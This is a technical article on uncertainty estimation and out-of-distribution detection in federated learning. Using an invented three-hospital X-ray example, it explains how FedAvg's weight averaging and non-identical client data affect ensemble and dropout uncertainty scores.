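# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in federated learning with non-identical client data

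## Federated averaging, unlike clients and the signals of uncertainty

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not hand over. These parties, called clients, may be phones, sensors or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server, which merges them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), proposed the method for mobile phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. Hospitals have a similar reason to use it, since privacy law restricts the pooling of patient records. However, an attacker can sometimes infer private information from the updates that clients send, as Koutsoubis, Waqas and colleagues note in *Future-Proofing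 Medical Imaging with Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

A deployed model will eventually receive inputs unlike its training data. An ordinary neural classifier still assigns such an input to one of its known classes, and may do so with a probability close to 1. Gal and Ghahramani showed this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) for points far from the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means giving such inputs a high uncertainty score so that a person can take over. Two common scores are the disagreement among several networks (an ensemble) and the variance of one network's output under random perturbation (Monte Carlo dropout). Researchers developed both for pooled data. In a federation, the clients' data usually differ, and *Exploring Uncertainty in Medical Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists OOD detection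 as an open challenge.

In an invented example used throughout, three hospitals train a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung tumour. A general hospital holds 6,000 images, mostly pneumonia and the rest tuberculosis. A chest clinic holds 3,000, mostly tuberculosis with some pneumonia. A cancer centre holds 1,000, all tumours.

### One round of federated averaging

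The standard training procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent, usually for several passes.
3. Each client returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The examples stay where they are.
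4. The server takes the mean of the returned weights, in proportion to the size of each client's dataset.

With $S_t$ for the chosen clients, the last step is

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad n=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k .$$

In the example, the general hospital has weight 0.6, the clinic 0.3 and the cancer centre 0.1. If they return values of 0.20, 0.50 and 1.00 for one parameter, its new global value is 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.37. The server repeats this for every parameter. The cancer centre, the only client with tumour images, therefore has a tenth of the weight in each average.

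FedAvg weights each client by $n_k/n$ because its objective is the average loss over all examples in the federation, which equals the sum of the clients' average losses, each multiplied by $n_k/n$. If every client took a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the model weights this way would give exactly the step that pooled training would take. However, clients take many steps between averages because communication is the main bottleneck. The equivalence no longer holds when, for example, a client with 600 images makes five passes in batches of ten, which takes 300 steps, before the server averages the models.

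Averaging the weights of two good networks may not produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged network performed badly when the two networks started from different random weights. When they started from the same random weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg relies on this effect, since every client starts each round from the same $w_t$.

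Federated averaging works less well when clients' data are distributed differently. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao et al., 2021) attributes this to drift, in which each client moves towards the weights that suit its own data. Those weights are far from the ones that suit all clients, so the average may be too. More local steps allow more drift.

### How client data differ

Data are "IID" when all examples come independently from one distribution. Client data in a federation are mostly "non-IID", and they can depart from IID in several ways. Here $x$ is an input and $y$ is its label.

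Label skew means that the mix of labels, $P(y)$, differs between clients. Li and colleagues give the example of specialised hospitals, and the three hospitals here are an extreme case because two of them hold no tumours. Feature shift means that the inputs look different from client to client, as when hospitals image pneumonia with different scanners. Quantity skew means that clients hold different amounts of data. Clients may also attach different labels to the same input, for instance when two hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria. Li and colleagues leave this case out because, they say, most federated studies assume a shared relation between input and label.

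Terminology varies between papers. In *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Koutsoubis, Yilmaz and colleagues split feature shift into two forms: either $P(x)$ varies while $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed, or $P(x\mid y)$ varies while $P(y)$ stays fixed. They call the second form "concept shift". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls it "concept drift" and uses "concept shift" for cases where clients label the same input differently. "Feature shift" here covers both forms that Koutsoubis and colleagues describe.

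Real federated datasets are hard to obtain, so most experiments split a public dataset among clients. One of the two most common ways to create label skew is to give each client a fixed number of classes. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had images of only two digits. With the same training settings, a convolutional network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on this split.

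The other recipe uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to 1. Hsu, Qi and Brown, in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), drew a class mix $q$ for each client from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix. A large $\alpha$ gives every client a mix close to $p$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, each client ends up with a single class. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. With five clients per round and one local pass, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the skew grew, compared with 86.0% for training on pooled data. Adding momentum to the server's update, so that each step carries over part of the earlier ones, kept accuracy above 75% under the same conditions, so poor accuracy at low $\alpha$ is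 partly due to plain averaging.

The same Dirichlet parameter value can produce strong skew in one paper and mild skew in another. Li and colleagues draw each class's shares across clients, rather than each client's shares across classes, which makes the clients unequal in size as well. They also apply their parameter, β, in full to every component of the distribution, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes. With ten clients and ten classes, a setting of 1 gives shares that average 10% under both schemes, but the standard deviation is about 21 percentage points under Hsu and colleagues' scheme and about 9 under Li and colleagues'.

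Li and colleagues created feature shift by adding noise of a different strength to each client's images, or by dividing handwritten digits by writer. They created quantity skew by drawing the clients' sizes from a Dirichlet distribution. They compared FedAvg and three of its variants on nine datasets. Label skew reduced accuracy the most, especially when each client had only one class. Feature shift and quantity skew had little effect on FedAvg's accuracy, except for feature shift on CIFAR-10. Perhaps for this reason, most work has concentrated on label skew, and *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that this imbalance may lead researchers to overlook the other kinds. Hospitals are likely to show several kinds at once, since Koutsoubis and colleagues report that sites differ in imaging protocols, patient demographics and disease prevalence. These comparisons concern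 only accuracy, and skew that doesn't affect accuracy may still affect an uncertainty score.

### Two ways to get many predictions for one input

Both signals of uncertainty need a set of predictions for the same image, which a deep ensemble gets from several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains $M$ networks with the same architecture, each starting from different random weights and seeing the training data in a different random order. The ensemble's prediction for a new image is the mean of the networks' class probabilities. The paper recommends $M=5$.

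Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the entire dataset. Bagging, an older technique, gives each member a random resample containing about 63% of the distinct examples, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their results worse. The members learn much the same function where the training data are dense. Far from the data, nothing constrains them to agree, so their different starting points lead to different predictions. The three hospitals' models, however, have each trained on a separate part of the data, so they can also disagree because of label skew.

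Monte Carlo dropout gets its predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero, and ordinary practice switches it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They pass the same input through the network $T$ times, with different units missing each time, and collect the outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$. For a single numerical output the predictive variance is

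$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx \tau^{-1}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^{2}.$$

The constant $\tau^{-1}$ represents noise in the data and is the same for all inputs, so only the spread of the outputs across passes affects which inputs rank as most uncertain. Gal and Ghahramani derive the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages predictions over all the weights that are plausible given the data.

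An ensemble multiplies training, storage and prediction by $M$, while Monte Carlo dropout needs one trained network and $T$ passes per input, which can run in parallel. In a federation, an ensemble also takes longer to upload. The larger MNIST network of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes each. At the upload speed they assume, 1 megabyte per second or less, a client needs about seven seconds or more per round to return one copy and over half a minute to return five. DLR's *Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, a guide from the German Aerospace Center to its own federated platform, recommends ensembles for robust estimates on complex problems and dropout where resources are short.

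Dropout requires an extra setting, the share of units to remove. DLR gives 0.2 to 0.5 as the usual range and advises users to calibrate the value on test data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used 0.1 for their digit experiment and found 0.5 worse. They trained on digits and tested on images of letters, which belonged to none of the ten classes. As they added members, the ensemble's uncertainty on letters grew much faster than that of dropout with the same number of passes, and dropout gave near-certain predictions for some letters. The ensemble was also fallible, since its members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1. The test was centralised, with all the digits in one place.

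### Entropy, variance and mutual information

Let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the predictions for one input, whether from $M$ networks or from $M$ dropout passes. Each is a list of probabilities $p_m(c)$ over the classes $c$. Their mean is $\bar p(c)=\frac1M\sum_m p_m(c)$, and entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

Predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the mean. It is 0 when the mean puts everything on one class and greatest when all classes are equally likely. Two further quantities measure how far the predictions differ from one another. Predictive variance, with $L$ classes, is

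$$V=\frac1L\sum_c\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\big)^2,$$

and mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the mean of the entropies:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

Three networks and the three lung diseases are enough to show how these come apart (natural logarithms):

| Predictions of the three networks | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the members | Mutual information | Variance |
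|---|---|---|---|---|
| All certain of pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All give each disease one third | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each certain of a different disease | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.22 |

The last two rows have the same predictive entropy, although the networks agree completely in one row and contradict each other in the other row. Someone who receives only the averaged probabilities cannot distinguish these two cases.

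Rearranging the definition of mutual information splits total uncertainty into two parts, which *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) interprets in the usual way. If one fixes a single network, there is no doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from noise or ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). The rest, the mutual information, is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which network to believe. More training data would reduce it, and it ought to be high for an unfamiliar image. Variance behaves much like mutual information, and *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) shows that it is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. "Ensemble disagreement" can therefore refer to either. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a third formula,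 the sum of each member's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mean, which is exactly $M$ times the mutual information.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes the use of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, arguing that it measures divergence rather than ignorance. The objection is strong in federated learning. Mutual information is zero when all the networks give the same prediction, even if that prediction reflects shared ignorance, as it would in the first row of the table if the X-ray were in fact a tumour. Networks from hospitals with different patients may also disagree on a kind of image that one hospital has in quantity, so mutual information can be high even though the federation as a whole is not ignorant.

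### AUROC and calibration

To test a detector, researchers mix ordinary test inputs with OOD inputs and compare the scores. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an uncertainty score $s$ it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})=s(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

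Suppose two ordinary X-rays score 0.1 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it sidesteps the choice of a threshold, as *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) puts it. A hospital that wants an alarm still has to choose a threshold, so many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this to mean the share of OOD images that pass as ordinary when the threshold accepts 95% of the ordinary ones.

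A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match long-run frequencies. For example, about 80% of the X-rays to which it assigns an 80% probability of pneumonia should show pneumonia. Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

Calibration and AUROC for OOD detection imply little about each other. A classifier that ignores the image and always returns 60% pneumonia, 30% tuberculosis and 10% tumour is perfectly calibrated in a population with exactly those proportions. But its uncertainty score is the same for every image, so its AUROC is 0.5. Another classifier might be 99% confident on every image of a known disease, correct on only 80% of them, and 97% confident on every OOD image. It is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1 because its confidence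 is always lower on OOD images. The usual calibration test also contains no OOD images, so it does not measure how a classifier behaves on them. Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, so it does not apply to mutual information or variance.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

When data is pooled, an image is "out of distribution" if it does not resemble the one training set. In a federation each client has its own training set, so the phrase can refer to quite different situations. Three X-rays that arrive at the general hospital illustrate them.

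| X-ray at the general hospital | Do any clients hold similar images? | Desired result from the global model | Desired result from the general hospital's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collapsed lung | No | High uncertainty | High uncertainty |
| A lung tumour | Yes, the cancer centre | "Tumour", with low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
| Pneumonia, from a new type of scanner | Same disease, different appearance | "Pneumonia"; high uncertainty if the change makes errors likely | The same |

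The collapsed lung is new to every client, and none of the three available answers is correct. "OOD input" on its own refers to this case. The tumour is a locally unfamiliar input, which means it is unlike the general hospital's data but well represented elsewhere in the federation. An alarm from the hospital's own model would be correct, but one from the global model would be false and would lose the benefit of training together.

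The image from the new scanner shows a known class with a changed appearance. It has a right answer, so we can measure accuracy on it, which we can't do for the collapsed lung. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) distinguishes "cross-client shift", the differences among participating clients, from "out-client shift", the differences between those clients and a domain from which none of them has data. Its experiments on out-client shift vary the features, so they resemble the case of the new scanner rather than that of the new disease. A changed appearance can also be local, if the clinic already uses the scanner and the general hospital does not.

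What an AUROC measures depends on which of these meanings is used. Tumour images are OOD for the general hospital's own model and should score high when that model is tested, but they are ordinary inputs for the global model and should score low in its test. The same scores on the same images can therefore give a high AUROC in one test and a low one in the other.

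## What averaging does to variance and entropy

A server can get an uncertainty score for an X-ray from the clients' networks in three ways. It can average their weights, as in FedAvg, and compute the score with the resulting network. It can run every client's network on the X-ray, average the predictions, and compute the score from that average. Or each client can compute a score with its own network, and the server can average the scores. The three results can differ widely, even for the same networks and X-ray.

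### Variance within and between clients

Take one numerical output, such as the raw score (logit) that a network gives pneumonia before it turns its scores into probabilities. Each client $k$ runs Monte Carlo dropout on the same input and gets outputs with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. Now pool the outputs so that client $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of them, usually $n_k/n$. The pooled mean is $\bar\mu=\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k$. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and client $k$'s mean square is $\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2$, so

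$$V_{\text{total}}=\sum_k\pi_k(\sigma_k^2+\mu_k^2)-\bar\mu^2=\underbrace{\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2}_{\text{within clients}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\pi_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between clients}}.$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of a mixture of the clients' predictive distributions is the average of the clients' variances plus the variance of their mean outputs. A server that only averages the clients' variance scores omits the second term, which is zero when all clients have the same mean output and grows as their mean outputs diverge.

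Fischer, Orescanin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Bayesian Deep Learning*, call the second term "disagreement". They note that some forecasters deliberately omit it because it tends to inflate the total, and that the remaining term is the expected variance of a client picked at random. That term is sensible if a single hospital's model will handle each X-ray, but it understates the uncertainty of a prediction that combines all the hospitals' models.

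The client weights also affect the between-client term. Suppose the general hospital and the clinic each give an X-ray a 10% probability of tumour, and the cancer centre gives it 90%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the variance between clients is 0.058. With equal weights, it is 0.142. Weighting by dataset size therefore reduces the effect of a small client's disagreement, even when the server keeps the between-client term.

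### The same split for entropy

Entropy has a matching identity. Let $p_k$ be client $k$'s class probabilities and $\bar p=\sum_k\pi_kp_k$ their mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p_k$ from the mean is

$$D(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_c p_k(c)\log\frac{p_k(c)}{\bar p(c)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its average over the clients is

$$\sum_k\pi_kD(p_k\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_k\pi_k\sum_cp_k(c)\log p_k(c)-\sum_c\bar p(c)\log\bar p(c)=H(\bar p)-\sum_k\pi_kH(p_k).$$

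The right-hand side is the mutual information, now with client weights. Hence

$$H(\bar p)=\sum_k\pi_kH(p_k)+I_{\text{between}},$$

and the entropy of the mean is never below the mean entropy.

For example, suppose two equally weighted clients classify X-rays as pneumonia or tuberculosis. For the first X-ray, both give pneumonia a probability of 90%. For the second, one gives pneumonia 90% and the other gives tuberculosis 90%. Each of the four predictions has an entropy of 0.325, so the averaged score is 0.325 for both X-rays. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.325 for the first X-ray and 0.693 for the second. The averaged score for the second X-ray leaves out the mutual information, which is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

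The server can therefore compute the total entropy from the averaged prediction, but it needs the separate $p_k$ to split that entropy into its two parts. For a numerical output, the average is a single number, so the server needs the separate predictions to compute any variance.

With dropout, each client has its own set of predictions, and the identity applies twice. Client $k$'s predictive entropy is the mean entropy of its dropout passes plus the mutual information $I_k$ among those passes. Substituting this gives

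$$H(\bar p)=(\text{mean entropy of single passes})+\sum_k\pi_kI_k+I_{\text{between}}.$$

If every hospital sends $I_k$, the usual epistemic score, the server's average is the middle term. It measures how much each network's predictions vary under dropout, averaged over hospitals. It can stay the same however much predictions differ between hospitals.

### Dropout variance after averaging the weights

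Averaging weights can lose some of the within-client variance as well. A single linear layer is simple enough to show this exactly. Dropout switches off each input $x_i$ with probability $p$, and most software divides the surviving inputs by $1-p$ so that the mean output stays the same. With $m_i=1$ for a surviving input and 0 otherwise, the output is

$$y=\sum_i w_ix_i\,\frac{m_i}{1-p}.$$

The variance of $m_i$ is $p(1-p)$. Dividing $m_i$ by $1-p$ divides its variance by $(1-p)^2$, which leaves $p/(1-p)$. The inputs drop out independently, so their contributions add up:

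$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_iw_i^2x_i^2.$$

Now give client $k$ the weights $w_{k,i}$. The mean of the clients' variances contains the mean of the squared weights, $\sum_k\pi_kw_{k,i}^2$. The averaged model's variance contains the square of the mean weight, $\bar w_i^2$. These differ by the variance of that weight across clients, so the averaged model's dropout variance falls below the clients' mean by

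$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_ix_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_k(w_{k,i}).$$

Suppose two clients of equal size have weights 3 and −1, with a single input $x=1$ and a drop rate of 0.5. The first client's output is 0 or 6 with equal probability, with mean 3 and variance 9. The second client's output is 0 or −2, with mean −1 and variance 1. FedAvg averages the two weights to 1, so the averaged model's output is 0 or 2.

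| What the server combines | Outputs it uses | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0 and 2, from the averaged model | 1 |
| Uncertainty scores | The mean of the two variances, 9 and 1 | 5 |
| Predictions from every dropout pass | 0, 6, 0 and −2 | 9 |

The mean prediction is 1 whether the server averages weights or predictions, so it can't be used to tell the two methods apart. The total variance is 9, of which 4 is variance between clients. Averaging scores loses the between-client variance, leaving 5. Averaging weights also loses 4 of the variance within clients, leaving only 1.

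This example is arithmetic for a linear layer, not a measurement of deep networks, and its weights of 3 and −1 are far apart. If the two clients instead ended a round with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, their mean variance would be 1.01 and the averaged model's would be 1, a loss of about 1%. How much the loss matters depends on how far the clients drift within a round.

In deep networks, averaging weights and averaging predictions no longer give exactly the same mean output. *Understanding and Improving Model Averaging in Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the outputs are approximately equal if the clients' weights are close together. The error grows with the square of the largest distance between a client's weights and the average. The outputs nearly match at small distances because a change in the weights changes the output roughly in proportion,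 and the clients' deviations from the average cancel.

Networks with nearby weights can still make very different predictions. Zhou and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients so that each held images from two classes. After local training, the clients' models misclassified about 80% of the test images, close to the lowest error rate possible for a model that predicts only two of the ten classes. The average of three such models had a lower loss and fewer errors than any of them. An averaged model can therefore be more accurate than the clients' models, but it doesn't show how much they disagreed.

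### When shrinkage harms detection

If averaging halved the variance of every input, the inputs would keep the same ranking, so AUROC would not change. An alarm threshold set before averaging would miss more OOD inputs, but halving the threshold would correct this. If averaging shrinks the variance of some inputs more than others, it can change the ranking, and no threshold can undo that.

The linear layer, now with two input features A and B, shows how this happens. Both clients have a weight of 2 on A, and their weights on B are 3 and −1, as before. One image activates only A and another only B, each with strength 1. The drop rate is again 0.5.

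| Score | Image with feature A | Image with feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the clients' variances | 4 | 5 |
| Total variance | 4 | 9 |
| Averaged model's variance | 4 | 1 |

If the image with feature B is the OOD one, the first two scores rank the pair correctly and the averaged model ranks it wrongly, so AUROC for this pair falls from 1 to 0. If the image with feature A is OOD, averaging the weights corrects a wrong ranking. The effect on detection therefore depends on whether clients' weights differ more on the features of OOD inputs or on those of ordinary inputs. Under label skew, they may well differ on the features of ordinary inputs, because each client learns from different classes.

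Shrinking all the logits by the same factor can change how inputs rank by predictive entropy, even though shrinking the entropy scores themselves by that factor could not, because the conversion from logits to probabilities isn't linear. Suppose a network gives one X-ray logits of 8, 8 and 0 for the three diseases, and another X-ray logits of 4, 0 and 0. Their predictive entropies are 0.69 and 0.18. Dividing all the logits by four gives entropies of 0.89 and 0.98, so the second X-ray is now the more uncertain one.

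### Variance collapse in deep networks

The clearest evidence that averaging weights shrinks a deep network's signals comes from outside federated learning. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi et al., 2022) trained pairs of networks independently, reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's, and then averaged their weights. The reordering was needed because hidden units have no fixed order, so the unit that detects an edge may be number 5 in one network and number 40 in the other. The paper then compared how much each unit's activation varied over a batch of training images in the averaged network and in the two originals.

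The variance fell from layer to layer, an effect Jordan and colleagues call variance collapse. In a 35-layer network trained on MNIST, it was almost zero by the final layers. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold by the final layers.

Variance loss begins in the first layer. Before any nonlinearity, a unit in the averaged network computes the mean of the two original units. If the originals have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is $(1+\rho)/2$ times the original. Matched units typically had a correlation of about 0.4, which gives a factor of 0.7, a loss of 30%. The calculation is not rigorous for later layers, but the losses are expected to compound, and the measurements agree.

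This is variance across images, whereas Monte Carlo dropout measures variance across random masks for a single image. The experiment did not test OOD detection, but it is indirectly relevant because if the last layers' activations are nearly the same for every image, any score would have little information with which to tell images apart.

Some of the information survives averaging. The paper's remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts each unit so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the original networks. This raised accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1% for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the original networks, and from below 1% to 56.5% for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Matching units between the networks first may not be essential. In *Harmony in Diversity* (2024), a study of network merging, wide VGG networks performed no better than chance after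 plain averaging but exceeded 70% accuracy after REPAIR.

Although rescaling alone restores much of the accuracy, the collapse can still change how the scores rank inputs. To explain why, *Vanishing Feature* (Qu and Horvath, 2024) separates each activation into a part that depends on the input and an offset that the network produces even for a blank input. If averaging multiplies every weight by 0.9, the input-dependent part of an eight-layer linear network's output falls to $0.9^8$, or 43%, of its original size. A bias added in the last layer passes through no later weights, so it shrinks far less. In the paper's eight-layer networks, trained on MNIST, the input-dependent part shrank towards zero and the offset came to dominate the output. The same pattern appeared in standard image classifiers. The nonlinearities and the final conversion to probabilities then act on a different mix of the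 two parts, which can alter the order of the scores.

### How much of this happens under FedAvg

All these networks started from different random weights, and no training followed the averaging. FedAvg's clients share a starting point in every round. The calculation for two units extends to $N$ quantities with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ between every pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big).$$

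With a correlation of 0.4, a hundred clients would keep 41% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.99 they would keep 99%.

*Vanishing Variance Problem in Fully Decentralized Neural-Network Systems* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2024) examined the extreme case of uncorrelated models in gossip learning, where clients exchange models without a server. Fifty clients, each connected to eight others, started from their own random weights and trained a small digit classifier. The variance of the weights within a layer fell nearly 50-fold early in training, and learning temporarily stalled. Rescaling the weights after each average removed the stall. Tian and colleagues argue that the same correction would change little in federated learning, because the server keeps the models correlated. Their argument is the strongest reason to doubt that full variance collapse occurs under FedAvg. However,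 they judged the models by weight variance and accuracy, and a model's uncertainty scores can change order even when it loses little of either.

One experiment on FedAvg itself does find uneven shrinkage. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2022) trained a MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with four degrees of label skew and examined the final global model's feature vectors. With stronger skew, variation in these vectors nearly vanished along more directions but remained along others. An OOD image that differs from ordinary ones mainly along a direction with little remaining variation would be hard to detect, though the experiment did not include OOD images. The clients' local models showed the same loss of variation, so averaging is not its only cause.

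Global weight shrinking is a deliberate intervention, so it is not further evidence of the same effect. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, which multiplies FedAvg's average by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 in each round. It works like weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small so that a network generalises better. On CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet $\alpha=1$, a small convolutional network reached 65.6% accuracy with $\gamma=1$ (plain FedAvg) and 69.3% with $\gamma=0.93$. With nearly identical client data the gain was similar, from 65.5% to 70.2%.

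Their full method, FedLAW, learns $\gamma$ and the client weights from a small dataset held by the server. *FedLWS* (2025) notes that such a dataset is hard to obtain, and instead shrinks each layer by its own factor. The best $\gamma$ was lower, meaning stronger shrinkage, when the clients' data were more alike. In the linear layer, a factor of 0.93 multiplies every dropout variance by $0.93^2=0.86$ and leaves AUROC unchanged. In a deep network, Li, Lin and colleagues expect rescaling to leave the function much the same because of the nonlinearities or normalisation layers. They tested this with loss and accuracy, which do not show whether an entropy score still ranks inputs in the same order.

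### Batch normalisation and the missing term

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, to which the law of total variance applies. During training, such a layer takes each unit's activations over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running estimates of the mean and variance, which it uses after training.

FedAvg averages these stored variances along with the weights. As Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, the result is too small when clients' activations have different means, because it leaves out the variance between those means. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and a unit's activations have variance 1 at each, with mean 0 at one and 4 at the other. FedAvg stores a variance of 1, but the variance over all the data is $1+4=5$. The layer divides by 1 instead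 of $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$, so the next layer receives activations with a variance of 5 instead of about 1. Chen and colleagues add that such errors may accumulate through the layers.

Here the missing term makes activations too large, the reverse of variance collapse. A second error can make them too small. Each client measures its stored statistics on its own model, not on the average that the server will build. If averaging the weights shrinks the activations, the stored variance is too large for the new model and the layer does not restore their size. Jordan and colleagues saw this effect when they averaged two independently trained ResNet20s. The averaged network classified 34.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with batch normalisation and 88.4% with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics afresh for each image. After REPAIR, both reached 92.0%. Which error is larger in a federation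 will depend on how much the clients' activation means differ and how far their weights have drifted.

Chen and colleagues remove both errors from the stored statistics. Before training, each client runs its data through the global model and records the means and variances. The server then combines them, including the between-client term. Since training changes the weights, a last round of measurement updates the statistics for the final model. The method also lets each client mix global statistics with those of its current batch during training. It gave lower error on CIFAR-100 than ordinary batch normalisation at every degree of skew tested. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) also derives a version of batch normalisation whose running mean and variance equal those of centralised training.

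These corrections restore the scale of each unit, which may indirectly improve an uncertainty score. They cannot recover the disagreement between clients, because rescaling a unit multiplies its dropout variance by the same factor for every image, and the server still has one network instead of the clients' several.

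## Ensembles and dropout when clients hold identical data

Federated training can weaken uncertainty scores even without skew, because each client has only part of the data and the server averages weights. Measuring this effect alone requires clients whose data come from the same distribution. Linsner, Adilova and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Approaches to Uncertainty Quantification in Federated Deep Learning*. They compared plain FedAvg with four kinds of ensemble, with Monte Carlo dropout and with a technique called SWAG. They assumed every client draws its examples independently from one distribution, as if each of the three hospitals treated a random sample of the same patient population. The clients then hold different images but roughly the same mix of classes.

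### Four ways to build an ensemble

In an ensemble of local models, each client trains a network on its own data without communicating with the others, and the ensemble averages the networks' class probabilities. Koutsoubis and colleagues credit this design with privacy and simplicity. However, federated learning is meant to let clients benefit from each other's data, and in this design each network learns only from its own client's data.

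An ensemble of global models comes from running FedAvg several times, each time from different random weights. Each run produces one global model that has learned from every client, so the members differ for the same reason as in an ordinary deep ensemble. As with any deep ensemble, the computation grows with the number of members. Linsner and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles need no additional communication, but this cannot be true of this method, since every run has its own uploads and downloads.

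The other two designs use several servers but no more resources than a single run of FedAvg. With fixed assignment, the clients form random groups of equal size, each with its own server. Each group runs FedAvg separately, so each model learns from only one group's data, and the ensemble averages the final models' predictions. With random assignment, every client moves to a randomly chosen server after each round, so each server's model eventually learns from most or all of the clients.

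*Fed-ensemble* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rotation with a stricter schedule. The server starts $K$ models from different random weights and divides the clients into groups. For each group it draws a random order of the $K$ models, and the clients it selects from that group train one model per round in that order. The server averages only copies of the same model. After $K$ rounds, each group has trained every model. Prediction still requires all $K$ models.

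Shi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust the disagreement among such models. For infinitely wide networks trained on a regression task, they prove that the $K$ trained models behave approximately like independent samples from one Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its mean and variance depend on the pooled dataset and on how the weights were initialised, but not on which client held which example, so disagreement would mean the same as in a centralised ensemble. The proof assumes that weights which fit the pooled data also fit each client's data, which is plausible only for very large networks.

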